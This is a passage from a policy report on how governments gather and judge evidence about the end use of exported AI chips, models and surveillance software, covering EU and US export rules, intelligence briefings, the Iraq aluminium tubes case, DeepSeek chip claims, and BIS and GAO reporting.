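Monitoring can reveal requests that don't fit a customer's stated business and warrant a follow-up, such as a clothing retailer submitting thousands of satellite images of airfields. But a news agency and an intelligence service may both request a translation of the same Persian text, and the provider does not see how either uses it. Some business customers also negotiate terms under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. Published totals of closed accounts, like counts of refused chip sales, leave out cases that went undetected.

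### European controls on surveillance exports

European Union law makes the intended use of surveillance software a reason to control its export. Regulation 2021/821 requires a licence to export listed surveillance products, such as certain phone-interception equipment, from the EU. Article 5 covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items". The regulation defines these as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

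An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if its national authority informs it that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. If the exporter learns of such an intended use through its own inquiries, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence where the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

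Under the European Commission's guidelines of October 2024, exporters should establish whether the product could count as a cyber-surveillance item, how a buyer could misuse its functions, and who the buyer and end user are. The guidelines define "aware" as having positive knowledge. A possibility of misuse is not enough, although an exporter may not remain passive. The American standard is easier to meet, because awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

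National licensing authorities check the exporter's answers, mainly before export. They can attach conditions to a licence, but Article 5 does not require anyone to find out later what the software is doing. The EU's published licensing figures count decisions, so they do not show how the software is used.

Article 5 would probably not have covered Unit 8200's storage on Azure, because ordinary cloud storage is not specially designed for covert surveillance. According to +972 Magazine, however, Israel's Justice Ministry warned in a 2022 opinion that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

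Evidence about exported software can emerge without the exporter's help, as a German case shows. In 2017 a copy of the FinFisher group's spyware turned up on a fake website aimed at supporters of the Turkish opposition. Press-freedom and civil-rights groups filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and in 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of the group with selling the spyware to Turkey without the required licence. The alleged sale predates the 2021 regulation. Spyware has to reach its victims' devices, where outsiders can find and examine it. A model that analyses recorded calls on an agency's own servers leaves no such copy for outsiders to find, so its discovery is more likely to depend on an insider.

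### American policy on model weights

The United States no longer has an export control specifically for model weights. Category 4E091 had applied to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS removed it in November 2026, along with a companion rule on weights produced abroad, Holland & Knight reports.

The abandoned text, preserved in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), would have produced some useful evidence. A cloud provider that helped to train such a model for a company based outside a group of favoured countries was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export it. The provider could hardly have overlooked the job, because performing 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 32,500 H100 chips. For certain transfers, the weights also had to stay in a facility that met security guidelines, so inspectors would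 have had a site to visit.

Tracking the finished model would have been much harder. The companion rule covered weights that a foreign data centre produced with controlled equipment, including versions later fine-tuned or compressed. To enforce this, BIS would have had to learn that a modified copy existed and show that it was derived from a controlled model. Comparing the two files might prove the link, but only if investigators could obtain the copy.

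The rules on support for weapons programmes and military intelligence remain in force, as do the conditions on models trained with licensed or rented chips, but both apply to weights only indirectly. A developer can generally send unpublished weights to an ordinary foreign buyer without applying for a licence, so BIS receives no declaration of the site, user or purpose that it could later check.

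The repealed control exempted published weights, so it would not have helped with them. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them on a private server without contacting the developer. A government would then need a seized computer, an intercepted message or a witness to find out what the model was being used for.

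## Executive and intelligence briefings as evidence

Police forces and intelligence agencies usually supply the intercepted messages and confidential witnesses that legislators hear about in briefings. An analyst preparing a briefing on the end use of exported servers might begin with an intercepted call in which two brokers discuss a delivery. An informant at the data centre may know the customer's name. Satellite images can show a new building and its cooling equipment, but not what the servers inside are doing. Customs entries and bank transfers may connect the building to a buyer, and the manufacturer may disclose its sales records.

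This material can reveal what a buyer hides from inspectors, but brokers exaggerate, informants may want money or revenge, and customs entries repeat whatever the smuggler declared. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence if the sources are connected. If an informant heard about a delivery from a broker whose call was also intercepted, both reports depend on that broker's word.

### Who hears the briefing

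In the United States, the president and senior officials receive the most detail. The National Security Act requires the intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures, with due regard for protecting sources. The most sensitive matters may go only to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

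The agencies' duty to inform Congress covers their own activities, so they need not send it every assessment of a foreign data centre. A briefing can also convey very little. Reuters' *US House Democratic leader says lawmakers need answers on Nvidia* describes a classified briefing that the CIA director and the Director of National Intelligence gave congressional leaders on 9 November 2026. According to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, it dealt mostly with Iran and only briefly with Nvidia. RedState's *What Was Nvidia's Board Told About Alice Huang* (2026) quotes Jim Himes, a member of the Gang of Eight, as saying later that month that he still did not know whether the FBI had opened a counterintelligence investigation into a Megaspeed executive, the subject of a disputed classified memo.

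BIS holds the licences and the results of end-use checks, but it answers mainly to other committees. Export law lets those committees demand licensing records, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee used this power to obtain the H200 figures. But Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, says he wrote to the Commerce Secretary three times in 2025 about diversion and remote access and never heard what the department was doing (RadarOnline, *GOP Rep. Warns Nvidia Investigation Could Lead into Trump Administration*, 2026).

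Because of this division, the legislators who know the intelligence may not be the ones asking the questions. On 1 December 2026, four representatives from committees other than the House Intelligence Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors. Drozdiak and Birnbaum, in *Nvidia CEO Huang to avoid intelligence panel scrutiny in Congress hearing*, report that the Intelligence Committee's chairman had kept his members out because the session was unclassified and he worried that one of them might hint at classified knowledge. His committee asked Huang to attend a classified hearing on 9 December instead, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

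Britain gives its legislators a narrower right to information. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints. The committee can ask the agencies for information, but a minister can refuse on grounds of national security, and the Act does not generally require the agencies to volunteer it. The committee mostly cannot examine current operations, so it might learn of a diversion network only after the agencies had finished their work on it. The prime minister can also remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports, but the published version must say whether this has happened.

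### Reading an intelligence judgement

*Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets common rules for how American intelligence agencies express their judgments and how sure they are of them. Congress ordered such standards in 2004. According to the National Intelligence University, one reason was that the agencies had stated levels of confidence without explaining them in an October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons.

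The directive ties each expression of likelihood to a range of probabilities:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. One analyst may judge it likely that a data centre serves an army on the basis of intercepted orders, payment records and an employee's account, while another reaches the same judgement from one untested informant. A single new report could overturn the second judgement. To keep confidence and likelihood apart, the directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence.

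Likelihoods also shrink when a conclusion depends on several steps. Suppose analysts are almost certain that a group of servers is at a certain site. If the servers are there, a front company very likely controls them, and if it does, they are likely to be running weapons simulations. The chance that all three statements are true is between 42 per cent (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.55) and 75 per cent (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80). The lower figure counts as "unlikely" on the directive's scale. A legislator who remembers only the words "almost certain" will be far too confident that the servers are running weapons simulations.

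Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, including a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance that someone planted it. They must separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. If a broker said on the phone that exported servers had reached Shenzhen, the broker's statement is information. The conclusion that the servers arrived is a judgement, and the conclusion that the army is using them is a further judgement. Analysts must also consider other explanations, and they are supposed to tell the reader when two agencies differ significantly.

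The directive does not apply to purely law-enforcement information, which includes much of what BIS agents and prosecutors collect on smuggling. It governs written analysis, not what a minister or an anonymous official tells a reporter about that analysis.

### The aluminium tubes

US intelligence agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, according to a New York Times reconstruction reproduced as *Alluminium tubes*. Until then, they had agreed that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Jordan intercepted a shipment that summer, so analysts could measure and test the tubes. They knew the alloy, dimensions, buyer and price, but had to infer what the tubes were for.

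The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge specialists, thought they were bodies for artillery rockets. Iraq already made an 81-millimetre rocket from tubes of the same alloy and size. The tubes' walls were also much thicker than those of the rotors in the centrifuge designs Iraq was known to have.

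Supporters of the centrifuge theory replied that Iraq had demanded better tubes than a simple rocket needed and had agreed to pay a premium for them. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* explains why neither point was convincing. Engineers outside the CIA noted that unskilled rocket builders might copy a foreign design as closely as they could, and would then need high-quality tubes. As for the premium, an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department a higher price for the same tubes than the one Iraq had negotiated.

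Iraq's secrecy was also weak evidence. United Nations sanctions banned the purchase whatever the tubes were for, so Iraq had reason to hide it. Much of the evidence offered for centrifuges likewise fitted both explanations about equally well.

In the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that the aluminium tubes Iraq had sought were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy disagreed, although it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both claims. The full classified estimate included these dissents, but by most accounts only a handful of senators read past the summary.

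The public version mentioned that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not say that these included the department with the centrifuge experts. The national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had gone further in September, saying on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to a nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* describes how the administration played down the dissents. The British government was more careful, and its own public dossier in September noted that no definitive intelligence linked the tubes to a nuclear programme.

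The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had returned to Iraq, reported on 7 March 2003 that it had found no evidence that Iraq intended to use the tubes for anything other than rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country for weapons, reported in September 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The group concluded that rocket production was the best explanation for the tubes.

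The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached a similar view that July from the evidence available before the war. It concluded, in findings excerpted by OnTheIssues, that the intelligence had not supported the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that the information available at the time had pointed to conventional rockets. The committee did not finish its review of policymakers' public statements until 2008, and the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney* reports that several Republican members dismissed the result as partisan.

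The attempted purchase was real and the agencies described the tubes correctly. Their mistake was to infer the use from the tubes themselves, which suited two uses. The use of an AI server is even harder to infer from its hardware, because a centrifuge rotor at least needs walls of a certain thickness.

### What officials said about DeepSeek

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, had "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. The official also said that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that this support went beyond publishing models that anyone could download. NDTV carried the Reuters report as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

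The evidence offered for military use was that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese armed forces and related organisations. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the count is right, a mention may refer to anything from a large contract to a request for software that works with DeepSeek's models. The official said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round the controls, but would not say whether it had succeeded.

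Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek did not respond. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s bought after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival's chief executive had claimed. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, cited records showing that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s. The records fit Nvidia's account of how DeepSeek built its R1 model, but do not rule out the use of other chips.

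In February, a senior administration official made a more specific claim, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced generation, and that the chips were "likely" in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment. In a written assessment, "likely" would mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, but an official talking to a reporter may not be using the word in that sense.

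The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the American chips and, as Virginia Business reports, would claim to have used chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Predictions like these are useful because outsiders can check them later. But a model with no trace of American chips could have been taken as proof that DeepSeek had removed the traces.

Traces remained, and in November 2026 the research group UnemploymentLabs published an analysis of six Chinese models, including two versions of DeepSeek's V4, probably the model the official meant. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains the method. Before training, software fills a model's weights with pseudo-random numbers. The chip divides this job among its processing units, so the number of units affects which value goes where. Nvidia's older Hopper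 chips, such as the H100, have 132 units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. The researchers regenerated the starting numbers for different chips and compared them with the published weights.

Training leaves some of a model's starting weights almost unchanged. For the smaller version of V4, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights selected for the test, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them. Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) gives these figures and adds that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese companies matched Hopper chips instead. The method therefore does not detect Blackwell in every model tested. Its code is public, but by mid-November no outside group had repeated all of the tests on physical chips.

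Nine months after the official claimed that DeepSeek used Blackwells, the study gave that claim strong support. It did not test the claim about Inner Mongolia. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the researchers stress that their findings do not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. DeepSeek could have rented them abroad, or created the starting weights on one set of chips and trained the model on another. In June, American officials worried about another possibility, that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms buy Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026). The study does not address the 2025 claim about military support, for which the government has still published no evidence.

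### Officials and executives with a stake

The administration's public statements on smuggling have varied with the occasion. In July 2025, while defending the administration's plans to export more AI technology, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the equipment consisted of "massive racks" weighing tonnes, which nobody could simply load onto a truck (Combs, 2025, *AI chip smuggling 'gets more airtime than it should'*). But smugglers need not move whole racks. According to a later press report, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, dealers preferred smaller eight-chip servers, which they took apart and reassembled in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of the sham data centres described in that report.

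A year later Kratsios himself accused Moonshot, another Chinese developer, of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using similar hardware in Thailand, as Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*. He may have learned more in the meantime. In November, Bloomberg found filings with Beijing regulators that placed 32 servers rented by Moonshot, with a different Blackwell chip, inside China. Moonshot disputed the filings, which then no longer mentioned it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens*. The rental contract dates from August, so even if the filings are accurate, they cannot confirm what Kratsios said in July.

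Whether the government acts on its information is a poor guide to how good that information is. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding the firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A legislator who assumed the evidence was weak because DeepSeek wasn't on the list would have been misled.

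Different officials may also be repeating the same evidence. On 22 November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, acknowledged on television that chips had "ended up in places that they should not". According to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China*, he cited a pending criminal case that he had brought against three executives as a prosecutor. His statement therefore adds little to the indictment, although it sounds like confirmation from the intelligence agencies.

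In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list five months earlier, although Huang testified that he could not recall when he learned of this. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that, when senators pressed him about the interview, he said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

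At the same hearing, on 3 December 2026, Huang said he believed that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. He blamed a complicated supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. That explanation also weakens his earlier assurance, because a company that doesn't know where its chips go after the first sale can truthfully say it has found no diversion even if much is occurring. The later statement is better evidence, partly because he made it under oath and against his company's interest.

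Private assurances are harder to assess. Attorney General Todd Blanche told President Trump that investigators had found no evidence that Huang had compromised national security, and Trump repeated this to Nvidia's board when he pressed it to reinstate Huang as chief executive. The board could not tell from his message how far the investigators had got or what they had looked for. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia scandal places Trump’s inner circle under bipartisan scrutiny* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner objecting that an investigation normally ends before anyone is cleared. Trump's investment accounts hold Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage the accounts independently.

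### The case for secrecy, and some remedies

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to withhold their evidence. If an official quotes an intercepted call, the people on it will change phones, and an informant whose report becomes public may be imprisoned or killed. Prosecutors also avoid discussing open cases, because suspects could destroy evidence and publicity could prejudice a trial. National Herald's *The Jensen Huang file* offers both reasons as possible explanations for the government's long silence about Megaspeed, along with a less creditable one, that a warning would have disrupted the government's trade policy.

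The DeepSeek study made its method public, so any developer can now defeat it by generating a model's starting weights on a different chip. If an intelligence agency had discovered the same technique, it would have had a sound reason to keep it secret and go on using it. But the agency could still have told the public, without revealing the method, which parts of its claim rested on technical evidence and which on inference.

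Legislators can examine more than the public can, if they have help. A senator with only an hour will read the summary of an estimate, but an aide with the right security clearance can read the whole document, compare it with last year's and ask the analysts what changed. The committees that oversee BIS need such aides most. The aides should be able to question dissenting analysts directly, because the official giving the briefing may not present the dissenters' best argument. In 2002, an aide who had spent a morning with the Energy Department's engineers would have learned about the rockets and the price quotation.

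ODNI already reviews samples of the agencies' written analysis against its standards and reports the findings to Congress. A committee could ask it to review their analysis of chip diversion. The review would test whether the analysts had described their sources and alternatives properly, although a well-argued assessment can still be wrong.

Partial declassification would help the public. An agency can usually publish a judgement, its likelihood and the level of confidence without naming a source, and can say which agencies disagree. It could also give separate judgements on the location, the user and the use. In DeepSeek's case, such a statement might have shown whether the government had direct evidence of a cluster in Inner Mongolia or had inferred it from purchases elsewhere.

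In July 2004 Senator Carl Levin told the Senate that the CIA had only just given him an unclassified answer to a question about an alleged meeting involving Iraqi intelligence (Congressional Record's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report* (2004)). The claim had helped to justify a war that was by then more than a year old. A fixed date for reviewing what can be released, set when officials first make a claim in public, would make such delays harder to prolong.

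## Reports required by law as evidence

A law can specify which officials must report, on what, to whom and by when. Officials may still report late or say very little, but Congress can check what they submit against the deadline and the list of required contents. A senator at a briefing usually has no deadline or list to check against.

The main reporting duty for American dual-use exports is in section 4824 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Annual report to Congress* (2018). By 31 December each year, the Secretary of Commerce must report to Congress on export controls in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September. The report must cover nine topics, including specific information on licensing processing times, but on end use it must include only "a summary" of enforcement actions, including those taken to monitor exported items. It does not have to include the results of checks, and the section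 sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

### The BIS annual report

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* covers end-use checks in three sentences. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 54 before shipment and 1,786 after, and its export control officers stationed abroad made about 88 per cent of them. BIS does not say how many checks were rated favorable, unfavorable or unverified. It also does not say how many involved AI chips, so the total does not show whether any did. By contrast, BIS does report licence processing times, which the law specifically required. The average was 62 days, which BIS compares with the previous year and with the 90-day legal benchmark.

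BIS also finished the report at least two months late. It was due on 31 December 2025 but mentions an indictment from March 2026. A 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 may explain part of the delay. By March 2026, the earliest visits in the total were about 17 months old.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has counted its checks in much the same way for years, so readers can follow the trend. Most of the figures below come from its *BIS Annual Report 2011*, *FY 2022 Annual Report*, *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* and the 2025 edition. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from two summaries by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise* and *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*.

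| Fiscal year | Checks | Countries | Before shipment | After shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 891 | Over 60 | 88 | 803 |
| 2020 | 987 | 37 | 74 | 913 |
| 2021 | 1,030 | 49 | 120 | 910 |
| 2022 | 1,151 | 54 | 84 | 1,067 |
| 2023 | 1,509 | 62 | 54 | 1,455 |
| 2025 | 1,840 | 73 | 54 | 1,786 |

For 2024, Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) report more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries, a figure from BIS's own review of the year.

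The total number of visits has doubled since 2011, but all of the growth is in visits after shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every visit before shipment, so it decided almost all of them without visiting the buyer.

Part of the 2023 increase in checks reflects better access to China, so a higher total does not mean that diversion has risen or fallen. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would move companies onto the Unverified List, and then the Entity List, if their governments kept delaying checks. BIS credits this policy with clearing a backlog of checks in China.

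Earlier editions gave slightly more information about results. In both 2022 and 2023, BIS reported that 25 per cent of its checks led to follow-up action, such as a licence denial or a referral for investigation, which would be about 290 checks in the first year and 380 in the second. The figure combines visits that pointed to diversion with visits that BIS could not complete, so it does not give the number of suspected diversions. The head of BIS, Alan Estevez, told Congress that about 75 per cent of the 1,151 checks had been favorable, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The 2025 edition contains neither figure, and BIS could legally drop them because Section 4824 had never required them.

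### An agency's account of itself

BIS's 2025 report describes a "major ramp-up in enforcement", with penalties rising from about $16 million in calendar year 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A comparison with 2023 is less favorable. BIS imposed $303 million in civil penalties alone in fiscal year 2023, nearly all of it on the disk-drive maker Seagate, compared with $108 million in fiscal year 2025. It also completed 147 administrative enforcement actions in 2023 and only 53 in 2025. However, it seized more shipments (232, up from 185) and detained more (705, up from 634). Readers can check BIS's claim because the bureau has to publish similar figures repeatedly, which would not be possible with a series of closed briefings.

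Figures are harder to compare when they cover different periods. The law requires the fiscal-year report to summarise licences approved for "proscribed persons". BIS reports that it granted 16 new licences to companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025. That period leaves out the first half of the fiscal year and includes three months after its end, so the fiscal-year total is missing. BIS contrasts the 16 licences, granted over nine months, with more than 2,100 granted over the four years of the Biden administration.

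BIS also asserts that in fiscal year 2025 export controls ensured that sensitive items "were not diverted to parties of concern". Later in the same report, it describes the Supermicro indictment as a landmark case. Prosecutors in that case allege that shipments went to China in April and May 2025, within that fiscal year, so if they are right, BIS's assertion is wrong.

BIS helped lead that investigation and can fairly take credit for it. But it omits the dummy servers that the conspirators allegedly used in a post-shipment verification, the part of the case most relevant to how far 1,786 such verifications can be trusted. BIS also calls all three defendants Supermicro executives, although one was an outside broker.

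BIS has at least made these claims in writing and under its own name, so a committee can ask the bureau's head to defend them, which nobody can do with an anonymous official's remark about DeepSeek.

The list of criminal convictions is the easiest part of the report to verify, because it gives names, charges and sentences that anyone can compare with court records. Two cases account for about 90 per cent of the year's criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. One concerned chip-design software sold to a Chinese military university, and the other concerned helicopter parts for the Philippines. None of the case summaries mentions AI chips or servers, though the list omits two sentencings that the courts sealed.

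### Details for two committees

Congress asked for more detail in the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which became law on 19 August 2025, according to Congress.wiki. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) says BIS must now report annually to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. For each licence application covered, BIS must give the applicant, the item, the end user and their location, the value, the submission date and the decision, as well as the date, place and result of any end-use check.

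With those details, a committee aide could see that BIS had approved a sale to a laboratory and that an officer who visited eight months later had failed to find the equipment. The aide could then ask whether BIS had approved any other sales to the same laboratory. An aide who had only a national total of 1,840 checks would not know to ask about that laboratory.

However, the Act covers only parties in countries under a US arms embargo that are on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a separate list of foreign military buyers. The report would not include a new front company in Malaysia. Being on the Pentagon's list, as Tencent is, does not bring a company's purchases into the report either. If BIS approves as few licences for Entity List companies as it says, much of the new report will describe proposed sales that did not go ahead.

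The public will see even less, because only the aggregate statistics are exempt from the confidentiality rule in export law. A full committee can release the rest if it decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. BIS may leave out anything that could jeopardise an investigation. Akin Gump point out that the committees could already request all this information. Under the Act they no longer have to ask, which matters because a committee can only ask about something it suspects.

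There is no public sign that the first report has reached the committees. This absence is weak evidence that BIS has failed to deliver it, because almost all of the report would be confidential.

### The European report

The European Union requires more public detail about licences. Under Article 26 of Regulation 2021/821, the European Commission must publish an annual report with the number and value of export authorisations by type of item and destination, as well as refusals. For cyber-surveillance items, the report must also give the number of applications by item, the member states concerned, the destinations and the decisions.

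A journalist can learn from the Commission's published data that a member state has licensed phone-interception equipment for a certain country, and so knows which government to question and roughly what to ask about. The BIS report does not provide this information. However, the Commission's data do not name the buyer, and they depend on figures from national authorities, which may withhold commercial secrets and security information. The regulation requires figures on infringements and penalties, but not on visits to buyers or what officials found there.

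### Why a failure rate is hard to interpret

The US State Department licenses most commercial arms exports and runs its own programme of end-use checks, Blue Lantern. Unlike BIS, it publishes the share of checks with unfavorable results. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report* reports that in fiscal year 2022 the department started 305 checks and closed 226, of which 67, or 30 per cent, were unfavorable. In 2024 the unfavorable share was more than a third, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. In 2025 it was under a third.

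An unfavorable result may mean that details in the licence application were inconsistent or that a foreign company never replied, so those figures do not mean that a third of American arms exports are diverted. BIS would rate a check "unverified" if it could not complete it for lack of a reply, so the two agencies' unfavorable rates would not be comparable even if BIS published its own.

Officials choose many cases for inspection because they look suspicious. Suppose 10,000 shipments leave the country in a year and officials flag 500 as risky. If 30 per cent of the flagged shipments and 1 per cent of the other 9,500 are diverted, the total is 150 + 95 = 245, or about 2.5 per cent of all shipments. Officials who inspect only flagged shipments will find a problem with about 30 per cent of them. Applying that rate to all 10,000 shipments would give an estimate of 3,000 diversions, about 12 times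 the actual number.

The rate can also mislead in the other direction. If officers mostly go where the host government welcomes them, they will miss the places where diversion is easiest. A falling rate may mean that buyers are behaving better, that smugglers are getting better at looking ordinary, or that officials are choosing worse targets. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has found weaknesses in how BIS selects shipments and assigns ratings, so a change in BIS's rate would be particularly hard to interpret.

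A random sample would avoid much of this difficulty. If BIS picked 300 shipments at random and found problems with 7, it could estimate with 95 per cent confidence that between about 1 and 5 per cent of all shipments had problems. This assumes that officers can enter the sites and recognise a dummy server. Three hundred visits would be about a sixth of those BIS made in 2025, and it could use the rest to pursue suspicious cases as it does now. Congress could require BIS to report the rate of problems in the random sample separately from the rate in suspicious cases.

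### Reports triggered by a violation

Some laws require a report when something goes wrong, rather than on a fixed schedule. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department must tell Congress promptly when it receives information that a foreign government may have substantially violated the terms on which it received American weapons, which cover their purpose, transfer and security. The department must also report any actual unauthorised transfer.

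GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examines how the department carries out these duties. It covers arms transfers between governments, not dual-use goods, but it is the most detailed public study of what happens between a suspected end-use violation and a report to Congress.

In February 2025, a Defense Department database listed 158 incidents, most of them reported to State since 2019. State had reported three violations to Congress in that period, and it could not show that it had assessed whether most of the other incidents met the legal test. Many may have been trivial, such as a hole in a fence, an example one official gave, so the gap does not prove that State broke the law.

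GAO found several reasons for this. Defense officials stationed abroad had no clear guidance on which incidents to pass on, and some hesitated to report minor breaches because doing so might upset the host government. The responsible State officials had no set procedure or time limit for investigations. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had been with them for more than three years. Another 43 cases were marked closed with no record of whether State had found a violation.

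Individual cases were worse than these totals suggest. One entry recorded that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile and gave its serial number. The case was closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO he had not investigated it. Another official did not remember a report that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation.

State officials also told GAO that they usually considered reporting to Congress only after confirming a violation. The law requires a report when a substantial violation "may have occurred", so Congress is entitled to hear before State confirms it. State took 30 weeks to decide what had happened in one unauthorised transfer and report it, counting from when it already had the information.

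GAO selected 12 incidents for closer study and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the governments involved while the incidents were under investigation. Legislators considering those sales could not infer much from the lack of a report. Somebody may notice if an annual report is missing, but when a report is due only after a violation, Congress cannot tell whether there was no violation or nobody reported it.

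Misuse is particularly likely to go unreported. GAO had already found in 2022 that the Defense Department's monitoring was not designed to detect whether foreign governments used weapons for unauthorised purposes. Inspectors mainly counted weapons and examined storage. Officials first learned of 12 of the incidents in the database from the news or social media. The State Department agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which include written criteria for deciding what to report and a record of each decision.

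### The supercomputer precedent

Congress once required a visit to every powerful computer sent to certain countries. In 1996, the executive branch stopped requiring licences for most high-performance computers going to civilian buyers and left exporters to judge which buyers were civilian. The following year, several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence. In November 1997, Congress responded by requiring the visits in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998.

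*Post-Shipment Verification of Export of High Performance Computers*, a U.S. Code provision usually cited as section 1213, required the Commerce Department to check each computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the measure regulators used at the time) after it was shipped to any of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Commerce also had to send Congress an annual list of each computer's destination, export date, intended user, intended use and the result of the check. If it had not checked a computer, it had to explain why in detail.

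GAO reviewed the first year's results in 1999:

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Commerce rated all 104 completed checks favorable, which might have looked like a perfect record in a summary of the kind BIS publishes today. Congress also received a list of what Commerce had not checked. China did not allow such visits before June 1998, which ruled out checks on 105 computers. Another 82 were exported there later without the Chinese end-user certificate that visits required. Commerce also disclosed that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user. It had not yet completed that check, so the apparent diversion was not included in the results.

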